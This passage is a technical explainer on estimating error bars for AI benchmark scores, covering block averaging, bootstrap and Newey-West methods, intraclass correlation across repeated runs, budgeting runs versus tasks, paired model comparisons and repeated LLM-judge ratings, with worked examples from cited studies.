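The usual rules for block length come from simulations, where getting more data takes only more computer time. Wang recommends 30 to 100 blocks, so a block should be no longer than one thirtieth of the series. Weigel and Janke find 100 to 500 blocks sufficient for most purposes, but they say reliable error bars need a series of about 10,000 autocorrelation times. By their definition, the autocorrelation time is 4.5 turns for c = 0.8 and 19.5 turns for c = 0.95, so the series would need about 45,000 turns and 195,000 turns respectively. A 200-turn run contains about 44 autocorrelation times for c = 0.8 and about 10 for c = 0.95.

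An evaluator who insists on 30 blocks has to make them very short. Cutting 200 turns into 33 blocks of six gives an estimated standard error that is 67% of the true value when c = 0.8 and 36% when c = 0.95. To have 30 blocks and keep the bias within 5%, the run would need about 1,400 turns when c = 0.8 and 6,000 when c = 0.95.

Jonsson is more optimistic and expects the first digit of the estimate to be right from about 20 autocorrelation times and the second from about 25,000. (Jonsson uses the exponential autocorrelation time.) The formula that Jonsson fitted to thousands of simulated series is less encouraging. For geometric decay, it puts the relative error of the estimated variance at about 66% for a series of 20 autocorrelation times. For the 200-turn run, it gives 55% with c = 0.8 and 80% with c = 0.95. (Jonsson's text quotes an error of 0.861 for a series of one autocorrelation time,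 but the fitted formula gives 1.45.)

There is also a formula for the best block length. Flegal and Jones add the squared bias of the estimated variance, which shrinks as 1/b², to its random variance, which grows as b/n. The sum is smallest when b grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so a series eight times as long needs blocks only twice as long. For geometric decay the result is

b = [ (2c/(1−c²))² n ]^(1/3)

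This gives blocks of 16 turns for c = 0.8 and 42 turns for c = 0.95 in a 200-turn run. The formula requires c, which is difficult to estimate from a short series. Flegal and Jones got very poor results in their examples when they left out the unknown factor and set b to the cube root of n, and they recommend the square root of n as a default. For 200 turns, this gives blocks of 14 and a standard error that is 83% of its true value for c = 0.8 but only 52% for c = 0.95.

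### An automatic test for when to stop

People who hope to find a plateau can easily see one in a noisy curve, and Jonsson's method replaces their judgement with a statistical test. Pairing neighbouring blocks changes the expected estimate only if the blocks are correlated, so the evaluator should stop pairing once there is no evidence of correlation at the current block length or any longer one.

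The series must have 2ᵈ values. After i pairings there are nᵢ blocks, and r̂ᵢ is the estimated correlation between neighbouring blocks. For each possible stopping point j, the method computes

Mⱼ = Σ nᵢ [ r̂ᵢ + (nᵢ − 1)/nᵢ² ]²

with i running from j to d−1. In independent data, r̂ᵢ is slightly negative on average because the deviations are taken from the series' own average, and the second term in the bracket cancels this. The variance of r̂ᵢ is about 1/nᵢ, so each term behaves roughly like the square of a standard normal variable. Their sum then roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with d−j degrees of freedom. The method picks the smallest j for which Mⱼ lies below a high percentile of that distribution, usually the 95th, and reports the standard error at that block length.

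The test assumes that the series is strictly stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of any stretch of values is the same wherever the stretch begins. It also assumes that the correlation fades to zero at long lags and that there are enough data for the chi-squared approximation. Jonsson leaves the user to check the first two conditions.

The third condition is hard to meet with a short series. A 200-turn run has to be cut to 128 turns to reach a power of two, which discards more than a third of the data. The test also has no statistical power when few blocks remain. With two blocks, r̂ is always −½ and the term is always 0.125, whatever the scores. With four blocks the term cannot exceed 1.55, and with eight it cannot exceed 6.13. The three terms therefore add up to at most 7.80, which is below 7.81, the 95th percentile for three degrees of freedom. The test accepts eight blocks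 for any data, so on 128 turns it never chooses blocks longer than 16.

If c = 0.95, even the longest permitted blocks give a standard error that is only 53% of the true value. Jonsson's method is supposed to warn the user if no block length passes the test, but the warning never appears because eight blocks always pass. Passing is weak evidence that the blocks are uncorrelated, since the test can hardly detect any correlation with so few blocks.

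### False plateaus

Even a clear plateau can give the wrong error bar, because neighbouring blocks can be uncorrelated at short block lengths before a slower process has had time to affect the data.

Suppose an agent follows one of two plans, passing 80% of turns under the first and 60% under the second, and its scores within each plan are independent. At each turn it switches plans with probability 0.001, so in the long term it spends half its time on each and passes 70% of turns. A 200-turn run has an 82% chance of containing no switch. In such a run the scores are independent, the block-averaging curve is flat from the start, and the estimated standard error is 2.8 percentage points under the first plan or 3.5 under the second. The run's average is close to 80% or 60%, which is about three standard errors or more from the long-term rate of 70%. Over many runs, the averages would have a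 standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

The evaluator can't detect this problem from that one run, whatever block length or test they use, because the other plan never appears in it. The correlation between plans fades over about 500 turns, so detecting it would take a run many times longer than that, or several separate runs. Weigel and Janke advise recording a longer series when there is no plateau. A false plateau is more dangerous than a missing one because the evaluator sees no reason to record more data.

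### Other estimators of the same variance

Several other methods estimate the same variance of an average, and each has a setting that plays the role of the block length.

Overlapping blocks start at every turn instead of every 25th. A 200-turn run has 176 overlapping blocks of 25, and the squared standard error is

SE² = b / [(n−b)(n−b+1)] × Σ (Bⱼ − x̄)²

Neighboring blocks share most of their turns, so the 176 overlapping blocks are far from independent. Flegal and Jones show that, for long series, overlapping reduces the variance of the estimated variance to two thirds of its value with separate blocks, which would lower the random error in the eight-block example from 27% to about 22%. Overlapping leaves the bias from short blocks essentially unchanged, and it can make intervals worse if the evaluator counts the blocks as independent. Flegal and Jones used n−b degrees of freedom for overlapping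 blocks, which gives practically the normal multiplier. With c = 0.95, 1,000 steps and blocks of about 100, their intervals from overlapping blocks contained the true mean 89% of the time, compared with 93% for separate blocks.

Newey-West standard errors, which are common in economics, add up the estimated autocovariances γ̂ⱼ with weights that fall steadily to zero:

SE² = (1/n) [ γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(L+1)) γ̂ⱼ ]

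with j running from 1 to L. Despite the different appearance, this is almost the same estimate as the one from overlapping blocks of length L+1. Flegal and Jones note that the two differ only in how they treat the ends of the series.

A popular rule for choosing L, the number of lags, gives a very small value. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) gives the rule as L = 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded down. For 200 turns, L is 4, which corresponds to blocks of five turns. The expected standard error is then about 60% of the true value for c = 0.8 and about a third of it for c = 0.95.

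*Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) gives step-by-step instructions for a more elaborate version, which uses those first few autocovariances to choose a better L. For 200 turns and noise-free autocorrelations, it chooses 10 lags for c = 0.8 and 11 for c = 0.95. The second series needs a much larger L, but the first four lags contain little information about how long the correlation lasts. The estimated standard error improves to about three quarters of its true value for c = 0.8 and just under half for c = 0.95.

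Simulations in regression problems show similar failures. In *Automatic Order, Bandwidth Selection and Flaws of Eigen Adjustment in HAC Estimation* (2025), nominal 95% intervals from three automatic estimators of this family contained the true value only about 70% of the time when the dependence parameter was 0.9, and those from a fourth did so 58% of the time. Making L very large doesn't fix this, because each extra lag also adds error from using the series' own average. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) shows this effect in spatial data, where standard errors are too small when the window is either too narrow or too wide.

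The moving-block bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. It draws blocks at random, with replacement, from all the overlapping blocks in the series and joins them until the new series is as long as the original. It repeats this thousands of times, recording the average of each new series, and uses the middle 95% of these averages as the interval. Drawing whole blocks keeps the correlation inside them but breaks it at every join, so short blocks cause the same bias as before. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) reports that some block-bootstrap intervals with a default block length of 10 fell about 8 percentage points short of their intended coverage, and suggests that the blocks were too short.

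The stationary bootstrap draws blocks of random length, and the evaluator sets their average. This reduces the effect of the arbitrary joins between blocks, but *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) describes the method as unattractive because its errors are larger than those of fixed-length blocks. The evaluator still has to choose a fixed or average length, and *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) notes that results can be sensitive to the block length and that the best length depends on the quantity being estimated.

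When blocks are few, the block bootstrap also understates the uncertainty in an average. Its variance lacks the k−1 correction, so with k blocks the standard error is too small by a factor of about √((k−1)/k), and the percentile interval doesn't account for the noise in that estimate. Shao and Politis tested the method on simulated series of 100 values with blocks of 3 to 16. The 95% intervals contained the true mean less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew with the strength of the correlation.

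Their remedy, fixed-b, treats the block length as a fixed share of the series instead of a negligible one and widens the interval accordingly. Like the t multiplier, it mainly corrects for having few blocks. It brought coverage closer to 95% in most of their cases, with only slightly wider intervals. A similar correction exists for Newey-West, and *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021) found it the most accurate of the compared methods in two models with 200 observations.

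### Thirty-six months of forecasts

*Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (Guan and Chen, 2026) shows how much these details can matter. It tested a system built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. At the end of each month from April 2023 to March 2026, the system predicted the ranking of seven investment styles, such as buying small-company stocks or cheap stocks. Each month's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, so zero means no forecasting skill. The 36 scores average +0.131, with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

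An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single months, gave a 95% interval from −0.023 to +0.282, which includes zero. The moving-block bootstrap, which allows for dependence between months, gave +0.013 to +0.268 with three-month blocks and +0.039 to +0.228 with six-month blocks, both of which exclude zero.

A negative correlation between neighbouring months can narrow the interval, and the estimated correlation was −0.14. But with 36 values, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is compatible with no correlation. Even if the correlation were exactly −0.14 and faded geometrically, it would narrow the interval by only about 13%. The bootstrap also lacks a correction for having few blocks, which brings the expected narrowing to about 17%. The six-month interval is 38% narrower than the ordinary one. Chance can easily account for the difference between 17% and 38%, since a standard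 error from six separate blocks has a random error of 32%, and overlapping the blocks reduces this only to about 26%.

The six-month interval implies a standard error of about 0.048. Restoring the missing factor of √(6/5) raises it to 0.053. With the t multiplier for 5 degrees of freedom, 2.57, the interval becomes −0.005 to +0.267, which includes zero. The same corrections change the three-month interval to −0.019 to +0.281, almost identical to the ordinary one.

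These repaired intervals may be somewhat too wide. Overlapping blocks contain more information than six separate ones, and if we assign them 7.5 degrees of freedom instead of 5, the lower limit of the six-month interval moves to +0.008. Shao and Politis also found that their corrected intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time when the correlation was negative. But if the choice of degrees of freedom for six blocks determines whether the interval includes zero, the interval cannot support a claim that the forecasts have skill.

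Guan and Chen report the ordinary interval as their main result and call the evidence underpowered. They also cite a p-value of 0.11 from a test that randomly flips the signs of the monthly scores. They use the block bootstrap only to check whether serial dependence had made the result look more significant than it was. There is no sign of that in the data, though 36 months is too short to detect dependence that lasts for years.

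## Repeated runs of the same task

Independent runs of the same task have no natural order, unlike monthly forecasts, but block averages can be computed from their scores in any order. One ordering of the same scores gives the error bar for new tasks, another gives the error bar for the tasks already in the benchmark, and many block lengths give neither.

### How independent runs become correlated

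Each task has its own pass probability, and runs of the same task are correlated only because they share that probability. An evaluator does not know the probability but learns something about it from every run.

Suppose a benchmark has a pass rate of 60% and an intraclass correlation of 0.744. If the first run of a task passes, the task is probably easy, and a second run passes with probability 0.6 + 0.744 × 0.4, or 90%. If the first run fails, the second passes with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.744), or 15%. In either case, a run of a different task still passes 60% of the time.

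A single score has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The intraclass correlation, 0.744, is the share of this variance that lies between tasks. The between-task variance σ_b² is therefore 0.744 × 0.24 = 0.179, and the remaining 0.061 is the within-task variance σ_w², which comes from random variation between runs of the same task.

### One set of scores, three error bars

Suppose this benchmark has 99 tasks and a model attempts each five times, which gives 495 scores. Treating these scores as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/495), or 2.2 percentage points.

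If the goal is to estimate success on new tasks of the same kind, repeating the evaluation would mean drawing 99 different tasks and running each five times. The variance of the average is then 0.179/99 + 0.061/495 = 0.00193, and the standard error is 4.4 points. If the goal is to estimate success on these 99 tasks, repeating the evaluation would mean rerunning the same tasks, so the first term disappears and the standard error is √(0.061/495), or 1.1 points.

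The pooled figure is too small for new tasks, because it divides the between-task part by 495 although the evaluator drew only 99 tasks. It is too large for the same tasks, because their difficulty would not change between runs.

Block averaging can produce all three numbers. If the file lists all five runs of the first task, then all five of the second, and so on, blocks of 5 are the 99 task averages. Each has variance 0.179 + 0.061/5 = 0.191, so the estimated standard error is √(0.191/99), or 4.4 points. If the file lists one complete benchmark pass after another, blocks of 99 are the five overall scores. Every pass contains the same tasks, so task difficulty doesn't affect the differences between passes. The variance between passes is therefore 0.061/99, which is a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and dividing by √5 gives an estimated standard error of 1.1 points.

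The table shows the expected estimate at other block lengths when each pass lists the tasks in the same random order. The values come from the formula [V(b) − V(n)]/(k − 1) in the discussion of short series.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Sorted by task: standard error in points | Sorted by benchmark pass: standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 165 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
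| 5 | 99 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 55 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 45 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 33 | 15 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

In the last column the estimate hardly moves between blocks of 1 and blocks of 11. A short block contains a few different tasks, and averages of different tasks scatter just as averages of independent scores would. An evaluator looking for a plateau would find one here and read off 2.2 points, the pooled value. Repeated pairing would not help, since doubling the block length never lands on 99. (In the column sorted by task, the small dip after 5 arises because blocks of 9 or 11 cut some tasks in two.)

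Sorting the file does not change the average, so it cannot change the average's uncertainty. It only changes the distance between the two results in each correlated pair, which is one to four places when the file is sorted by task and 99, 198, 297 or 396 places when it is sorted by pass. If the evaluator knew the true correlations and summed over every lag, the variance inflation for new tasks would be 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98 in both orderings. A sum that stops after 20 lags includes all the correlated pairs when the file is sorted by task and none when it is sorted by pass.

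The file's order can also be misleading if easy tasks come before hard ones within each pass. Neighbouring scores are then similar, so the curve rises for a reason unrelated to the runs.

Grouping the scores explicitly by task is safer and leaves no block length to choose. If the error bar is meant to cover new tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 99 task averages divided by √99. If it covers only repeated runs of the same tasks, the evaluator estimates the variance within each task, averages it over the tasks and divides by the total number of runs to get the squared standard error. With R runs of a task and an observed pass rate of p̂, the unbiased estimate of the variance within that task is p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1).

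The five pass averages also estimate the same-task error, but the estimate is much noisier with only five blocks. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that precision is lost because comparing whole passes doesn't use the fact that the runs are independent on each task separately.

However, the spread of pass averages can show that runs in the same pass are not independent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 passes of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, with an average score of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If all runs were independent, the expected standard deviation would be at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, reached only if every task were equally hard. With 23 passes, chance could explain the gap between 4.7 and 5.4. But if tasks differed enough in difficulty to give an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the expected value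 would be 3.3 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain a gap that large. Tasks in the same pass therefore probably shared some source of variation, which the within-task formula would miss.

### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

The numbers in the example match a real experiment. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, and dropped one because some responses to it were missing. They ran 16 models on the remaining 99 problems, five times each under a detailed prompt and five times under a minimal one, and LeetCode's judge graded all 15,840 runs. The main results use the detailed prompt, and the medians exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or beyond the experimenters' control.

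The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, with values from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. Pooled 95% intervals were a median of 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the same problems. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and its pooled interval was 8.6 points wide from end to end, compared with 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the same problems.

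Zhou and colleagues also simulated data with known pass rates to check how often each interval contained the true rate. With an intraclass correlation of about 0.76, the pooled interval contained the pass rate for new problems in 67% of simulations. The interval meant for claims about the same problems contained it in only 35%.

When the results are generalised to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all of the top three (86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%). On the 99 problems themselves, nine of the 15 pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the published within-problem variances. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite led Qwen-Plus by 5.5 points, which is 3.5 standard errors on these problems, but the data do not show that it would also lead on a new set.

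More runs would have done little to settle how the models rank on new problems. Unlimited runs remove the within-task variance but leave the between-task share, ρ, so repetition can narrow an interval by at most 1 − √ρ relative to a single run per problem. This limit is 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the worked example, going from one run to five narrows the interval by 11%, and going from five to infinitely many narrows it by another 3%.

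Repetition does so little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.3 where that setting was available. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Zhou and colleagues warn that their limits may not hold at the higher temperatures common in repeated sampling.

Strong agents can be even more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, reports five runs of OpenAI's Astra on each of 50 tasks. The model passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. The intraclass correlation is about 0.93, so the 250 runs estimate the score about as precisely as single runs of 53 different tasks would. The standard error is 4.6 points if the score is generalized to new tasks and 0.6 points if it describes only these 50.

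#### What the order of the runs could show

These formulas all assume that runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues checked this in two ways. Under the detailed prompt, the average pass rates for runs 1 to 5 were all between 59.5% and 60.3%, and a test for differences between them gave p = 0.90. Among problems with mixed results, runs with neighbouring numbers agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, so there was no sign that neighbouring runs were more alike.

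These checks have little power to detect drift over time. Each model's requests went to its provider in batches, so the run number is only a label, and nobody outside the provider knows which request the system processed first. Neither check would detect a change over the hours of a batch job, or a stored answer that the provider returned for all five requests. A stored answer would, however, push the intraclass correlation towards 1, which only Qwen-Turbo approached. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the time of each request or interleaving the requests.

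#### Counting the luck twice

The bootstrap can give the interval for new tasks without a formula, but resampling can easily add too much randomness. The job-search company Indeed compared several versions on its engineering blog, using simulated data with 200 inputs and five runs of each. Drawing inputs at random and keeping all five runs of each gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Also redrawing the runs within each input raised that to 98.9% and made the intervals 31% wider. Each input's average already reflects the random variation in its runs, so the second draw counts that variation twice.

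Zhou and colleagues used the two-stage version, which widened their simulated intervals by less than 5%. This is consistent with Indeed's result, because Indeed's simulated data had an intraclass correlation of only 0.025, so nearly all the variance was due to chance and counting it twice mattered.

Indeed also tried replacing the runs of each input with their most common answer. With three runs, the resulting intervals contained the single-run accuracy only 6.7% of the time, because they estimated the accuracy of a majority vote, which is usually higher. For example, if each answer is right with probability 0.7, a vote of three is right with probability 0.78.

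### Measuring the two parts

The agents that Mustahsan and colleagues tested were somewhat less consistent than the models on LeetCode. On the three levels of GAIA, from easiest to hardest, GPT-5 with web search had intraclass correlations of 0.774, 0.745 and 0.629, and GPT-4o with search had 0.561, 0.662 and 0.304. On 50 questions from FRAMES, the correlations for eight systems ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 0.71, but its table lists 0.735.) GPT-5 with search was the most accurate of the eight on FRAMES but the least consistent by this measure.

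The intervals in the paper's tables do not use its first formula, which counts every run as independent. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, the table gives 77.3% plus or minus 8.5 points, which matches the spread of the 50 question averages. The first formula would give plus or minus 1.5 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues' estimates of the intraclass correlation are also too high when runs are few. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, the estimate was 0.428 from two runs per question, 0.341 from eight and 0.304 from 64. Most of this decline follows from their formula, though they call it regression to the mean. The formula uses the variance of the question averages as the between-question variance, but with T runs per question it also includes run-to-run noise with variance σ_w²/T. Given their 64-run figures, this extra term alone would produce estimates of about 0.48 from two runs and 0.35 from eight.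 Zhou and colleagues correct for it by subtracting σ_w²/T.

With that correction, two runs of each task are enough for a first estimate. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that change outcome is an estimate of the within-task variance. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports two passes of GPT-5 mini over 278 tasks that involve operating web page controls. Both passes scored 52.5% because the changes in outcome, which affected 17.3% of the tasks, cancelled out. The within-task variance is therefore about 0.087 out of a total of 0.249, and the intraclass correlation is 0.65. If someone ran the same tasks again, the score would have a standard error of 1.8 points.

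### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Suppose the evaluator cares about new tasks and pays for each task once and for every run. The variance to minimize is (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N, where N is the number of tasks and R the number of runs of each. The budget fixes N times the cost of one task with its R runs. Substituting for N and minimizing over R gives the rule that Zhou and colleagues use:

R* = √[ (σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) ]

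In the example, the first ratio is 0.34. If writing and checking a task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per task is about six. If new tasks cost nothing beyond their runs, R* falls to zero, and the best practical choice is to run as many tasks as possible once each. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run of each task improves precision only when a new task costs more than about 5.8 runs.

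The exact number of runs per problem matters little near the optimum. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design if problems were ten times as expensive as that design assumes, and 9% wider if they were a tenth as expensive. They see a stronger reason for a second or third run in the fact that a single run per task cannot separate the two parts of the variance. A single run still gives a valid error bar for new tasks, because the usual formula is correct in that case, but it cannot show how precise the score is for the same tasks.

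Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, base a sampling design on this last point. They estimate the average score over a fixed list of planned runs, such as five runs of each of 880 programming tasks, when the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the second run nearly always agrees with the first, the remaining runs are unlikely to change the score much, so the interval can be narrow. In a replay of recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the design's intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

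When the tasks are fixed, the best number of runs for each task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's pass probability, so a task that always passes needs no repetition. If 80% of the tasks always gave the same result and the rest were equally variable, spending every run on the rest would cut the variance to a fifth of what equal numbers of runs would give. The evaluator does not know the pass probabilities in advance, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes an equal number of pilot runs for each task, followed by an unequal division of the remaining budget. The estimate remains unbiased if the evaluator fixes the weight of the pilot beforehand. A short pilot can still be misleading, because a task with a 10% pass rate has a 43% chance of failing eight runs in a row.

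Detecting small gains takes many runs even when the tasks are fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. Each configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

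Adding tasks also has limits when the goal is to rank models regardless of scaffold, the software that gives an agent's model its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to see how reliably they produce such rankings. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.097, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three scaffolds, a small sample for a claim that should hold across scaffolds.

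### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Repeating runs often helps much more when comparing two models than when scoring one. If both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their scores task by task, which cancels any difficulty that affects both equally. Random variation between runs remains because it is separate for each model, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it.

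Wang calls the between-task part data noise and the within-task part prediction noise. For models A and B, with pass probabilities a and b on a task, the variance of the difference between one run of each splits as

Var(A − B) = Var(a − b) + average of [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]

where the variance on the right and the average both run over tasks. The first term is the data noise of the comparison and the second its prediction noise. If the models find the same tasks hard, a − b varies little and the first term is small.

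Suppose two models both have the variances from the 99-task example, and their pass probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. The between-task variance of the difference in their scores is 2 × 0.179 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.036, and the within-task variance is 2 × 0.061 = 0.123. The between-task share of the variance is therefore 0.23, compared with 0.744 for a single score. Increasing the number of runs per task from one to five reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.0 points to 2.5, or by 38%, compared with only 11% for a single score. With five runs, an evaluator who ignored the pairing and combined the two models' separate error bars would get 6.2 points instead of 2.5.

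Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times, and the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. In a comparison of two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the data part was about one sixth of the prediction part. Averaging 36 answers per task would make the two parts about equal in that comparison. The total standard error would then be √2/6, or 24%, of the original prediction part, so a difference about a quarter as large would be detectable.

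Wang gives an empirical rule for when each model answers each task once: the standard error of the paired difference is close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Because the rule is based on observation, it can fail for an unusual pair, but readers can use it to judge many published comparisons that report only the scores.

Whether prediction noise dominates depends on the settings and on what the evaluator compares. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise was about the same. Indeed's study tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, the instruction raised accuracy by 42 points, and the intraclass correlation of the difference was 0.89 because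 the same questions benefited every time. Five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, the difference was −1.0 points and the correlation was 0.02, and five runs narrowed the interval by 54%.

Repeated runs help most when the difference between two agents is small, but whether the agents differ on the tested tasks and whether they would differ on other tasks remain separate questions. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tests a modified coding agent against the original on 128 tasks, running each agent four times per task. The modified agent succeeded in 118 of its 512 runs and the original in 97, a gain of 4.1 points. Counting only run-to-run noise, the gain is 2.9 standard deviations, so the two agents very probably differ on these tasks. The tasks came from 19 code repositories, and a test of whether the gain would extend to other repositories gave a one-sided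 p-value of 0.04. The experimenters had set a threshold of 0.025 in advance, so they recorded the gain as not confirmed.

That experiment also shows that the pooled formula can overstate the noise when the tasks are fixed. The reported 2.9 standard deviations imply run-to-run noise of about 1.0 point for one agent's score, while the pooled formula gives about 1.75. Reports rarely state which kind of error bar they print. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, is an exception. It reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and states that the task set is held fixed.

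### Repeated ratings by one model judge

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers, and evaluators often average several of its verdicts on the same answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested how much the extra ratings add. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 ratings. Human labels showed which answers were correct.

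The groups here are the judged answers. Zhang and Martinez computed the correlation separately for right and wrong answers so that the difference between them would not inflate it. The remaining correlation reflects the judge's tendency to accept or reject a particular answer, including mistakes the judge makes persistently. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings of an answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, and even unlimited ratings would be equivalent to fewer than two. Across all the data, the limit was 3.13. At the median correlation, treating ten ratings as independent made the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

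Larger judges were not reliably better in this respect. With the benchmark's standard prompt, the two highest correlations came from a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 26 billion. The judges' own ratings of how difficult an answer was to assess explained at most 35% of the excess variation. All seven judges are small by current standards, so the exact values may not apply to the judges that leading laboratories use.

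Majority voting also fails when ratings are strongly correlated. In simulations where each rating was right about 86% of the time, a vote of ten independent ratings was right 99.6% of the time. When the ratings had a correlation of 0.9, the vote was right 86.5% of the time, the same as a single rating. A judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again, so a majority vote probably won't correct the mistake.

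Ten ratings still give a good estimate of how often this judge would accept this answer if asked many more times, because they are independent draws for that purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether the answer is correct, or how often the judge errs on new answers, needs human labels or more answers to judge. Zhang and Martinez fitted a statistical model to 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, treating repeated ratings as independent. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate computed from the human labels. Adding a single parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced part of the test, with intervals about twelve times as wide.

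## Shared prompts and shared sessions

Scores on questions about the same passage, prompts built from the same template or tasks run in the same session can depend on one another, just as scores from repeated runs of a task do. Grouping the scores by task misses this dependence because it treats different tasks as independent.

If smaller groups are nested within larger ones, the evaluator needs to group only by the largest. For example, repeated runs of a question all belong to the same passage, so grouping by passage accounts for dependence between runs as well as between questions.

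### The grouped standard error

Miller starts from the naive squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

SE² = SE²_naive + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (x_ic − x̄)(x_jc − x̄)

Here x_ic is score i in group c, and x̄ is the average of all n scores.

Within each group, the squared deviations and the products add up to the square of the group's total deviation. The formula therefore needs only the size m_c and the average B_c of each group (apart from a negligible difference between n and n−1 in the naive part):

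SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c [m_c (B_c − x̄)]²

With k groups of equal size, Miller's variance estimate is Σ(B_c − x̄)²/k², where B_c is the mean of group c and x̄ is the overall mean. Block averaging gives Σ(B_c − x̄)²/(k(k−1)), which is larger by a factor of k/(k−1). Apart from that factor, Miller's method is therefore block averaging with each group as a block. The benchmark's design sets the blocks, so there is no need to look for a plateau, and the order of the file does not matter.

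For example, a model answers five questions about each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 2 and 1 right, or 60% overall. The naive standard error is 11 percentage points. Miller's formula gives 16 points, and the block formula, with k−1, gives 18.

An evaluator who suspects that the passages are related can still use longer blocks. Merging passages from the same source document into one group should raise the standard error if the source affects scores and leave it about the same if it does not.

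In Miller's measurements, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, partly because DROP has more questions per passage. DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages estimate the mean score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would. RACE-H has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, equivalent to about 2,900 independent questions. Scores on questions about the same passage are also less correlated in RACE-H. If all passages had the same number of questions, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.54 for DROP and 0.09 for RACE-H.

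#### The group bootstrap

The group bootstrap works like the block bootstrap but draws whole groups, such as passages with all their questions, instead of stretches of a series. When the groups are equal in size, the variance of the resampled averages is exactly Σ(B_c − x̄)²/k². This matches Miller's formula, which also divides by k² rather than k(k−1). Drawing single questions instead of whole passages would give the naive error bar.

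Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Indeed recommends a version that groups runs by input. This version assumes that the inputs are an independent random sample from the target distribution, rather than the full population, and that runs of the same input do not affect one another, for example through a cache. Resampling cannot correct for a failure of either assumption.

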